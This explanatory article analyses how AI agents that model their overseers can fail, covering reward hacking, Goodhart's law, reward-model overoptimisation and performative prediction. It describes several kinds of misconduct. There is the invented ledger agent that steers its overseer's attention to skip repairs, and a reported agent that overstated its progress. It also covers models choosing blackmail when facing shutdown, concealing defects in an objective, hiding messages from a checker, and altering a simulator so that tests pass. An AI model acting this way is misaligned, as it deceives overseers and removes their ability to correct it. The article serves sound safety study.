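# How AI agents that model their influence on the world and on their overseers can fail

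## What changes when an AI models its own effect on its overseer?

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, such as a program that plays a video game or a language model that repairs a company's code. An overseer, which may be a person, a group or another program, usually judges the agent's work and can correct the agent when the work is bad. A grader is a program that judges automatically by turning the agent's output into a number. The agent's score is the number or approval that developers train or direct it to obtain. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the score is usually called the reward.

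The score stands in for the true value of the outcome, which is how good the outcome is by the standard the designers intended. An overseer sees only part of what the agent did, has limited time and sometimes makes mistakes, so a high score doesn't guarantee a high true value. How much the two differ depends a good deal on what the agent can predict. The agent's world model is whatever in it makes such predictions possible, and need not be a separately designed component. An agent whose world model covers its overseers, their opinions and its own effect on those opinions has ways of raising its score that other agents lack.

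The argument uses words like "belief" in a weak sense that doesn't assume a mind. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) counts a system as having beliefs about a domain if it can make predictions or answer questions about it, and as having goals if it optimises some objective function. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a stricter test, proposed by Ward and colleagues, in which an agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed that the thing is true, and would act differently had it observed that the thing is false. An experimenter can run that test on a program by changing the input and checking whether the behaviour changes.

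### The three steps

At step one, the agent predicts how its actions affect its score. This lets it plan to raise the score instead of repeating whatever worked before, but its plans can already go wrong. Taylor and colleagues describe a learner that plays video games for points. If it finds glitches that yield very high scores, it will exploit them and ignore the parts of the game its programmers were interested in. The learner predicts the score as part of the game, without modeling an overseer.

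At step two, the agent predicts what the overseer believes and how those beliefs produce the score. It can then tell work that is good from work that will look good, and skip whatever the overseer won't miss. Taylor described one such case in a 2016 talk, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. A system writes stories and a human scores them. The system may do better by plagiarising, even if it is no cleverer than the human, because copying a story is easier than searching all the books it might have come from.

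At step three, the agent predicts how its own actions change what the overseer believes. Before this step, it had to take the overseer's blind spots as given. Now it can create new ones through how it words a report, the order in which it presents evidence, or which faults it leaves in plain view. The same ability can also help the overseer. A good teacher predicts how an explanation will change a pupil's beliefs, and an agent could use the same kind of prediction to make its work easier to check. Whether the agent uses the ability to mislead or to help depends on which behavior the score rewards.

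An agent can also learn some of this behaviour without modelling anyone's beliefs. If it is never rewarded for repairs that nobody notices, enough trial and error will teach it to stop making them. An agent that models its overseer can work out in advance which omissions would benefit it, even with an overseer and a task it never encountered in training.

### A ledger with twenty errors

In an invented example, a firm gives an agent a ledger that contains 20 errors. The overseer reads the agent's report, looks through the ledger and awards a grade of 20 minus the number of errors that the overseer believes remain. The agent's objective is this grade minus 0.5 for each repair it makes, where the deduction could represent computing time.

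At step one, the agent treats the grade as a count of the errors left in the ledger. It expects each repair to add one point to the grade and take half a point of effort, so it fixes all 20 errors and nets 10 points. At step two, it predicts that this particular overseer would notice 12 of the errors and miss the other eight. Fixing those eight would take 4 points of effort and gain nothing, so it fixes only the 12 and nets 14. At step three, it also predicts how its report will affect the overseer. If the report walks the overseer through three entries, the overseer will have little attention left for the rest. The agent fixes only those three. The overseer checks them, finds them in order and concludes that the ledger is clean, so the agent nets 18.5.

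| What the agent predicts | Errors repaired | Errors left | Grade | Cost of repairs | Net result for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How actions affect the score | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Also what the overseer believes | 12 | 8 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Also how its actions change those beliefs | 3 | 17 | 20 | 1.5 | 18.5 |

Someone who watches only the grade sees a perfect 20 every time. More generally, if the overseer would notice *n* errors, the agent's best net result is 20 − *n*/2, and it leaves 20 − *n* errors in the ledger. Each error it keeps the overseer from noticing therefore gains it half a point, because it avoids the work of a repair. If repairs took no work, the agent would net 20 whether or not it steered the overseer, so the score would give it no reason to steer. The score would also give it no reason to fix the hidden errors.

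The table leaves out the risk of discovery. Suppose that the overseer sees through the steering report with probability *p* and then gives it a grade of zero. The report is then worth 18.5 − 20*p* on average. The safe alternative, fixing the 12 noticeable errors, is worth 14, so the two are equal at *p* = 0.225. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) gives a general version of this calculation for an agent that chooses between a deceptive action and an honest one. Deception is the only rational choice if every chance of discovery the agent can entertain is below the critical value, and honesty is the only rational choice if all of them are above it. If some are below and others above, either action can be rational. The real chance of discovery affects the choice only through the agent's beliefs about it, so even an excellent audit will not deter an agent whose world model cannot represent audits.

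The step-three report can deceive without containing anything false. Deception here means intentionally causing another to hold a false belief that one does not hold oneself. A truthful account of three entries is deceptive if the agent chose them so that the overseer would assume the other 17 were fine. Current agents do something similar. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by language-model agents, compares their behaviour with and without an incentive to mislead, and finds more deception with the incentive in all three of its tasks. In the cases it describes, overstatement and omission were more common than outright invention. In one run, an agent correctly diagnosed a software defect and proposed the right fix, but left the file unchanged. It recognised that the visible tests did not cover the inputs that would expose the defect, and then reported more progress than it had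 made. The run resembles the ledger at step two in that the check would not catch the error. It doesn't establish that the agent represented anyone's beliefs, since noticing the gap in the tests would have been enough to produce this behaviour.

### Where the argument came from

The idea grew out of a more general argument by Omohundro (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would by default have reasons to pursue certain subgoals, such as acquiring computing power. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into the "instrumental convergence thesis". An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve its objective, and the thesis holds that some instrumental goals help with almost any objective. One of Bostrom's examples is goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later, so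 it has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal. Bostrom allows exceptions. For example, an agent might alter its own goals to make itself trustworthy to others.

Philosophers still disagree about how much the thesis predicts. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) formalised the claim that power is a convergent goal and concluded that it has "at least an element of truth" but perhaps limited predictive use. This doubt applies less to the ledger argument, even though the argument derives from the thesis, because it concerns one agent with a known score and a known overseer and makes no claim about what most possible goals have in common.

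Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the overseer's beliefs into the discussion. In the passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own ends once it is strong. His stranger example is more useful here. An AI expects its programmers to shut it down and build a successor with a similar goal, so it has no particular reason to survive. It deliberately malfunctions in some reassuring way. The engineers who examine it think they have learned something, and they trust the next system more. The malfunction serves the AI's goal only through what the engineers conclude, so it is an example of step three alone.

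Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, asked what abilities an agent needs before such problems can arise. *Advanced agent properties*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, lists these abilities and the problems each one brings. Consequentialism means choosing actions for their expected consequences, and this alone makes instrumental strategies possible. Big-picture strategic awareness means knowing facts such as that the agent runs on computing hardware and that the hardware has a switch. An agent that models other agents psychologically can foresee that its programmers may get in its way, and may conceal facts about itself. With a realistic model of human psychology, it can guess which results the operators expect to see and show them those results. The abilities matter in combination. For example, Yudkowsky (2017) writes in *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence* that there is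 probably no need to worry about an AI resisting its off-switch until the AI knows that the switch exists and that pressing it would interfere with the AI's goals.

Arbital's *Programmer deception* states the incentive most exactly. An agent has an incentive to deceive its programmers if their believing something false would let it reach a better outcome, by its own objective, than the best it can reach while they believe only true things. In the ledger, the agent can score at most 10 points with a correctly informed overseer. The overseer's existing blind spots raise that to 14, and the steering report raises it to 18.5. The incentive is therefore 8.5 points, 4 of which were there before the agent influenced anybody.

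A fable in Arbital's *Context disaster* follows an AI through the same steps. Programmers train it to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can do so only by performing its tasks well. Then it gains control of some simple robots and discovers tickling, and the programmers rewrite its objective to rule that out. Later it learns about heroin from Wikipedia. By now it can model its programmers well enough to predict that they would object to it giving people heroin, and it remembers what they did after the tickling. So it holds off and behaves as reassuringly as it can until they can no longer stop it.

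The page also expresses the difference between the two episodes in symbols, using *V* for true value and comparing the AI's expectation of *V* with the programmers'. In the tickling case, both expectations are positive at the start, and things go wrong only when new options appear. In the heroin case, the programmers' expectation is positive but the AI's is already negative, meaning that the AI knows the outcome will be bad by the programmers' standard and they don't.

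Taylor and colleagues (2016) consider a learning system that can represent its programmers' beliefs and desires. If the programmers discover a fault in the system's objective function, they will want to repair it. The repaired system would pursue different objectives, so the current ones would probably go unachieved. The system therefore has "a natural incentive to conceal any defects in its objective function". Soares and Fallenstein had already written in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* that most goals would give an agent incentives to deceive its operators and resist being debugged. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite the default incentives not to.

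Hiding a defect in its objective is more serious than padding a report on a ledger, and it requires more of an agent. The ledger agent misleads its overseer about one piece of work to save itself some effort. An agent that hides a faulty objective misleads its overseer about itself, to protect everything it might achieve later. It must have a goal that extends beyond the current task, and it must treat correction as a loss. The ledger agent needs neither, so evidence that agents pad reports is not automatically evidence that they hide faulty objectives.

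### What would have to be true

The argument rests on four premises, and it fails if any one of them does.

The agent must have a model of its overseer that is good enough for the case at hand. In the ledger example, leaving an error in place saves 0.5 points and loses a full point if the overseer notices, so it is worthwhile only when the chance of notice is below one half. An agent that knew only that the overseer catches 12 errors in 20 would put that chance at 0.6 for every error and fix them all. To gain by leaving an error, it has to know something about which ones the overseer is likely to miss. How many capable agents will have such knowledge, and whether they could do without it, are empirical questions, and the evidence has changed quickly. Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness* described the algorithms of its day as nowhere near representing their own situation usefully, but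 that is no longer true. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts an experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which several leading models worked in simulated companies, faced shutdown or replacement, and chose blackmail and other hostile acts against the people who could shut them down.

The agent must also act on its model of the overseer. A bookkeeper may know which pages the boss skips and still do them properly. Training on a score doesn't guarantee that the agent's objective is the score, and an agent might predict its overseer's mistakes without ever choosing an action because of them. The blackmail experiment shows that models sometimes do act on such predictions, but its designers built the setting to bring out the incentive. *The Veto Variable* notes that such tests measure whether the behaviour exists under pressure, not how common it is.

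An agent can exploit its overseer's judgement only if that judgement contains mistakes. If the overseer would notice all 20 errors whatever the report said, every version of the agent would go back to making 20 repairs, for a net of 10. But even an intelligent overseer can miss things. Taylor and colleagues imagine one system that draws pictures of cats and a second, more intelligent one that checks the pictures for hidden messages. If the first encrypts its messages with a recipient's public key and puts them in the lowest-order bits of the image, which would look random anyway, the second has no effective way to find them. Most oversight is far less difficult than this, and a few small mistakes in the overseer's judgement may not seem worth exploiting, at least until the agent searches hard for them.

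Finally, the agent's design and training must leave the gain in place. A firm could stop charging the agent for repairs, or have a second overseer check the entries that the report omits. It could also try to build an agent that never reaches step three, but Taylor and colleagues reject safeguards that depend on a system's ignorance of something it could discover, or on its failure to think of a strategy. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the same thinking that finds a clever solution to a hard problem also finds a way around the programmers' constraints.

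Rewarding honesty directly is also difficult. Arbital's page on programmer deception considers a bonus for every true belief the programmers hold. A powerful enough agent would maximize this bonus by filling the universe with tiny "programmers" who believe that even numbers are even, and it would have to deceive a few of the real programmers to do this.

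## Why would small errors in the overseer's judgement matter?

An overseer whose grades are right on average can still approve bad work, because the agent submits the plan with the highest score rather than a typical one. A score is the plan's true value plus the overseer's error, so a plan can come top because it is good, because the overseer overrates it, or both. The more plans the agent compares, the more extreme the highest score will be, and the more it matters whether extreme scores come mostly from value or from error.

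This is the selection effect behind Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later, through Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*). The saying doesn't indicate how much damage to expect, which is sometimes very little.

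### Picking the best of many plans

Suppose the true values of possible plans follow a standard normal distribution, so the average plan is worth 0, about two thirds of plans lie between −1 and 1, and roughly one in 740 is worth more than 3. The agent draws a pool of plans at random and submits the one with the highest score. If the overseer made no errors, the submitted plan would be worth 1.54 on average in a pool of 10, 3.24 in a pool of 1,000 and 4.38 in a pool of 100,000.

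In the first invented case, the overseer's errors are also normal, unrelated to true value, and have half its standard deviation. The variances add, so the scores have a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and true value accounts for 1/1.25 = 80% of it. With normal distributions, the highest-scoring plan's score splits in the same proportion, so on average 80% of it is real at every pool size. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves the general version, in which the real share is the variance of true value divided by the total variance. A bigger search therefore still finds a better plan on average, although the plan's true value tends to fall a little short of its score.

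In the second case, the overseer rates every plan correctly except for one in 10,000, which it overrates by 10 points. The average error is only 0.001. But an overrated plan wins whenever the pool contains one, since no correctly rated plan scores near 10. A pool of 100,000 contains about ten overrated plans, and the winner is the best of those ten, with an expected true value of about 1.5 instead of 4.4.

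| Plans compared | True value with a perfect overseer | Case 1: winner's score | Case 1: winner's true value | Case 2: chance of an overrated plan in the pool | Case 2: winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.1% | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 9.5% | 2.94 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 4.90 | 3.92 | over 99.99% | 1.50 |

In the second case, the agent does slightly worse with 100,000 plans than with 10. The overseer would also have trouble finding the problem by ordinary testing, because if it checked its grades on 1,000 random plans, it would have a 90% chance of seeing no errors.

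### An agent that makes its own errors

Both cases assume that the agent draws plans at random, so it needs about 10,000 draws, on average, to find one that the overseer overrates. An agent that models the overseer can work out what makes a plan overrated and write one on its first attempt. The size of the pool then hardly matters, and neither does the average error of 0.001, because it describes randomly drawn plans.

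Creating an error in the overseer's judgement does harm when it uses resources that could have produced true value, as it did with effort in the ledger example. Suppose an agent has ten hours. An hour of real work adds 1 point to both true value and score, while an hour of polishing adds 1.01 points to the score and nothing to true value. Polishing scores only 0.01 points more per hour, but the agent will polish for all ten hours, and the overseer will get none of the 10 points of true value that real work would have added. If the agent could instead add 10 points to the score of any plan without using any resources, it would add them to its best plan, and the overseer would still get the best plan, with an inflated score.

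*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical case with a more serious trade-off. A coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of outages, and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Its score rises, but the grid is now at serious risk of a blackout.

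### How quickly large errors become rare

The errors in the second case are all the same size, but real errors vary, and their effect depends largely on how quickly large ones become rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if F̄(*x*), the chance of exceeding *x*, falls more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. This means that e^(*tx*)F̄(*x*) goes to infinity as *x* grows, for every *t* > 0. Stock-market returns are a standard example. Normal distributions have light tails, and so does any error with a fixed maximum size.

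The distinction matters for a common safeguard in training language models on human feedback. Developers start from a policy (an agent's rule for choosing actions) that they more or less trust, and penalise the new policy for departing from it. They measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over all actions of P log(P/Q), where P is the action's probability under the new policy and Q its probability under the old one. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and large if the new one often does things the old one almost never did. Picking the best of *n* plans gives a divergence of about log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.4 units (called nats) for 10 plans and 10.5 for 100,000.

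Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that penalizing divergence from a trusted policy can fail completely. If scores under the trusted policy have a heavy tail, then for any target score and any limit on divergence above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. If the heavy tail comes from the overseer's errors and true value has a light tail, the average score can grow to infinity as the divergence goes to zero, while true value ends up no better than under the trusted policy.

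The proof works by making very high scores slightly more common. Suppose the chance of a score above *x* under the trusted policy is 1/*x*³, which is a heavy tail. A score above 1,000 then has a chance of one in a billion. A new policy that raises this chance to 1% and otherwise behaves as before gains at least 10 points on average, with a divergence of about 0.15 nats from the trusted policy. If it instead raises the chance of a score above a million to one in 100,000, it again gains at least 10 points on average, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the chance of a score above *x* were e^(−*x*), a light tail, the same two changes would each produce a divergence of about 10 nats, so aiming for rarer and larger scores would not reduce the divergence needed for the same gain.

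The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both score and divergence would grow during ordinary training with a penalty, so true value could grow too. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on divergence. Once the agent reaches the cap, it can still raise its score by making each exploit more extreme, and stay within the cap by exploiting less often or letting the quality of its other work slip. When scores are already large, letting quality slip lowers the score much less than exploiting less often does.

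Reassuringly, they also proved that if error and true value are independent and both have light tails, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes true value grow without bound.

### What happened to learned graders

The experimental work began with reward models, which are graders that developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. In 2022, measuring how far one can safely optimise against such a grader took a great many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans and treated its score as the true value. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices and optimised language models against the smaller ones.

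True value rose at first and later fell, while the small grader's score kept climbing. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, true value followed *d*(α − β*d*) when the optimiser picked the best of *n* answers, and *d*(α − β log *d*) under reinforcement learning. The first formula, chosen using pools of up to 1,000 answers, later predicted the results for pools of up to 60,000. Under that formula, true value peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both the value of *d* at the peak and the maximum gain. Larger graders had smaller values of β.

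Gao and colleagues connect the loss in α with ordinary noise, as in the first invented case. They attribute β mostly to graders scoring answers unlike any in their training data. For example, a grader might learn that longer answers are better, which is true only up to a point.

The same pattern appears with other training methods. *Direct alignment algorithms* train a language model on human preferences without a separate grader, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits them too, with GPT-4's verdicts standing in for true value. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse. When there is a separate grader, its accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how it will perform under optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a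 survey, reports that graders that reason before giving a score beat simpler ones on validation tests, but that the advantage shrank, and often reversed, once another model trained against them.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes an easily identified fault in a grader, which had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. The language model learned to apologise and kept doing so until training collapsed.

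None of this work established how much feedback a given amount of optimisation requires. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that if developers train the grader on *M* comparisons and allow a divergence of *K*, the gain in true value grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log *M* and *K*. Data limits the gain because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers and, in their model, provide no information about any others. The agent can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2*M*, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws increases.

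To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter grader as the source of truth and trained smaller graders on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. Their formula accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain. For the smallest graders, a plain logarithm fitted about as well as its square root, so the slow growth is better established than the exact curve. They haven't tested the formula on human preferences.

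The overseer's feedback has to grow as fast as the agent's search. The safe divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by 2.3 nats. The agent uses up that increase whenever it makes its pool ten times larger.

### Do light tails or limited search keep the problem small?

Heavy-tailed errors may be mainly a theoretical concern. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts, and most of the results looked light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have gained only about 0.02 points, with a divergence of more than 13 nats. They couldn't rule out more exploitable texts among the more than 10^2000 possible ones, but the results are evidence that these reward models weren't heavy-tailed in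 a way that an agent could easily exploit.

Gao and colleagues saw true value fall, though it should have kept rising if the tails were light and the errors were independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors weren't independent, and that features that fool a grader also tend to make answers worse. Endless apologies are one example.

Even light-tailed errors can mislead a search if they depend on a plan's true value. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, an overseer grades very good and very bad plans perfectly, but its grades for mediocre plans (those worth between −1 and 1) have normally distributed errors with a spread of 2. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true value. Yet nearly all of the highest scores go to mediocre plans, so a hard search for high scores picks plans worth at most 1.

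Majka and El-Mhamdi analysed the case where true value and error are both normally distributed but correlated. Let *a* be the variance of true value, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance, which is negative if the overseer tends to overrate bad plans. Among plans that score above a high threshold *m*, the average true value is about *m*(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*). The first invented case has *a* = 1, *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0, which gives the earlier figure of 80%. Score and true value become almost uncorrelated among the top plans, but average true value still rises with *m*. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this kind of outcome benign.

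Their result requires true value to vary more than the error does. Without that condition, the same formula can turn negative. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, every extra point of score lowers true value by a quarter of a point, although nothing in the example has a heavy tail. They also constructed a heavy-tailed case in which the worst plans get the largest errors. True value then falls to its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) had proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that tails determine whether too much optimisation is merely useless or harmful, but these examples show that tails are not the only factor.

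Even where the guarantee holds, true value may recover too slowly to help. In the second invented case, the errors are independent of true value and never exceed 10 points, so they have a light tail, and true value eventually recovers as the pool of plans grows. But a pool of 10 million plans contains about 1,000 overrated ones, and the best of those is worth 3.24. Returning to 4.38 would take about a billion plans.

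The stronger part of the objection is that search is often limited. An agent that writes ten drafts and submits the best is in the top row of the table, where neither kind of error does much damage. Many everyday uses of AI probably look like this. But training is also a search, and a much longer one. Gao and colleagues found that divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when nothing limited it. An agent that can predict the overseer's mistakes also gets the benefit of a long search without doing one. Gao and colleagues left this possibility out of their study because they thought the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately. They warned that their formulas might not hold for stronger models.

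Marklund and colleagues consider the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed score based on outcomes. They prove a lower bound on how much information about the designers' preferences the score must contain for the agent to stay safe. The bound is the product of two numbers. The first measures how far the safety threshold lies above the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal. The second is 1/*p*, where *p* is a capable agent's best chance, averaged over environments, of bringing about any one particular outcome.

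How alarming this is depends on the numbers. If true value runs from −1 to 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary goal yields 0.01 and *p* is one in a million, then the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which any developer could supply. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a coding agent, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and a safe score would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome, or of one cluster of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the rest. They acknowledge this as a limitation, and it's a big one, since learned graders are useful because they generalise.

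### Settling for less than the best

If the danger lies in choosing the highest-ranked plan, the agent could settle for a lower one. Taylor and colleagues listed this as a research problem called "mild optimization", which means designing systems that pursue a goal without trying too hard. The best-known proposal is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced it with the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer takes plans from a trusted source, such as a record of what people do, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*.

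A quantilizer makes any plan at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the trusted source. Its plans therefore do at most 1/*q* times as much harm on average as plans from that source, whatever errors the overseer makes. This limit holds even if the agent causes those errors on purpose. For example, if people would write a particular misleading report once in a million times, a quantilizer with *q* set to 1% would write it at most once in 10,000 times.

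In the second invented case, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% picks an overrated plan 1% of the time, and its choice is worth 2.64 on average, compared with 1.5 for taking the top plan of 100,000. With *q* = 0.1%, the average rises to 3.06. With *q* = 0.01%, the top fraction consists entirely of overrated plans and the average drops to zero. The best *q* depends on how common the errors are, which the overseer doesn't know.

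Maier, Maier and David (2025) centre their argument in *Take Goodhart Seriously* on developers' inability to locate the breaking point in advance. Developers would need to know the tail of the error, and therefore the true value, which nobody can write down. They conclude that developers need a limit on optimisation that leaves a safety margin. They also regard the harmful regime as a plausible default for general-purpose AI. That claim is harder to accept, because the theorems they rely on cover only particular families of distributions, but the case for a safety margin doesn't depend on it.

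Quantilizers have other drawbacks. They can only choose among things that the trusted source might do, so they are little help with a problem that no human plan comes close to solving. Small risks also add up. At *q* = 1%, an agent that makes 1,000 separate choices will almost certainly pick at least one overrated plan, and will pick about ten on average. That is tolerable when an overrated plan is merely disappointing, but it makes quantilizers useless when a single one is enough to cause a disaster.

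A penalty on KL divergence is easier to build into training, but it offers weaker protection. Gao and colleagues found that it improved true value no more than stopping training early would have, though they cautioned that this result might depend on their settings. They also noted that divergence is a poor measure of how hard an agent is optimising. A small, well-aimed change in behaviour can have large effects while adding little divergence. For an agent that influences its overseer, that change might be a single well-placed sentence.

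Developers can also cap the score, which removes the heavy tail. This works well enough for Atari games, where researchers routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, where capping would backfire because the agent would have no incentive to avoid huge losses, the ones its owner most needs it to avoid.

Another option is to retrain the grader on fresh feedback as the agent changes. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of optimisation into *k* rounds, with a new grader for each, adds β*d* log *k* to the final true value. Going from ten rounds to a hundred therefore helps as much as going from one to ten, but takes 90 more rounds of human feedback instead of nine. The extra rounds don't reduce the ordinary noise in α.

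Marklund and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, an agent that optimises a score gently enough can get better results than no optimisation at all, even if the score contains very little information about what the designers want. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It guarantees that a good amount of optimisation exists, but doesn't give developers a way to find it. Every limit that keeps an agent away from the overseer's worst errors also keeps it away from some of the best plans.

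## What goes wrong when a system's outputs change what it is scored on?

Perfect grading doesn't help if the system can change the events that determine its grade. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI forecaster's estimate of the chance of a run on a certain bank, in which many depositors withdraw their money at once. A high estimate frightens readers into withdrawing, and a low one reassures them. Suppose also that three forecasts are self-fulfilling, so that printing 5%, 50% or 95% makes that number the actual chance of a run.

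The forecaster's score depends on its squared error, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the run happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast that makes itself true has an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0475 for 5%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.0475 for 95%. The forecaster therefore does best by forecasting 5% or 95%, and its score doesn't favor calm over a run. It doesn't have to deceive anyone, since all three forecasts are true once the newspaper prints them. It can reduce its expected error by making the outcome nearly certain and therefore easier to predict.

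Social scientists worried about such effects long before AI. As Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing them could make them false. In the 1950s, Herbert Simon and others proved that an accurate public forecast always exists, even when people react to it, if small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome. If reactions are abrupt, an accurate forecast may not exist. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which officials order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid surge exceeds 50%. If distancing always prevents the surge and a surge is otherwise certain, every forecast above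 50% is too high and every other forecast is too low.

### Stable forecasts and desirable ones

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the problem into machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it changes the distribution of what it predicts. In one of their examples, a bank judges a loan applicant to be risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

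They distinguish two standards for a predictive model. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower error on the data that the model itself brings about, so retraining on that data changes nothing. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is scored on the data that it would itself bring about. In a simplified version of their coin example, the chance of heads is 70% plus one fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable because it produces a 75% chance. Retraining also leads there, since a forecast of 50% produces a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% produces a 74% chance, and so on. But the optimal forecast is 83.3%. Although it produces a chance of only 76.7%, its expected squared error is 0.183, against 0.188 for the stable forecast, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

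Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable point, with error close to the optimum, if the world reacts mildly enough and the error measure meets certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise, it may never settle. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining does settle, but on the model with the highest error when each model is scored on the data that its own use produces. In his later paper, Perdomo proved that a forecaster that can randomise can always be made well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the observed frequencies, even if people react abruptly. Such forecasts may still explain none of the variation in outcomes, as with the perfectly calibrated 50% forecast of a bank run.

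Neither standard refers to true value. The 95% forecast is stable and has low error, but almost everyone would prefer the 5% forecast. This problem differs from that of an overseer who overrates bad plans. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, cautions against treating performative prediction as just another name for Goodhart's law.

The forecaster may not even report a stable forecast. A proper scoring rule, such as squared error, gives a forecaster its best expected score for reporting its true beliefs, provided that the report doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied the case where the report does affect the outcome in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. In their version of the bank run, a forecast of *p* produces a run with probability *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9), so a forecast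 of 10%, 60% or 90% produces a run with exactly that probability. Working out the squared errors gives the following.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The best-scoring forecast is that a run is certain. This forecast is false, and it makes a run more likely than any true forecast would.

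Oesterheld and colleagues proved that under every strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring forecast is sometimes inaccurate, even when only one accurate forecast exists. If the world's reaction to the forecast is smooth but otherwise random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it gives some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. They also simulated 948 random reactions in toy worlds with five possible outcomes. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced averaged 0.10, and it exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of cases.

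### How training can bring out the incentive

A forecaster that learns only from past data never gets a better score for changing the future, so it isn't obvious that a real system would learn to do so. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) suggests several ways this could happen. The system might search for the forecast with the highest expected score. Competition between systems might favour those that happen to influence events. A system trained on history might also start using its influence once people act on its forecasts.

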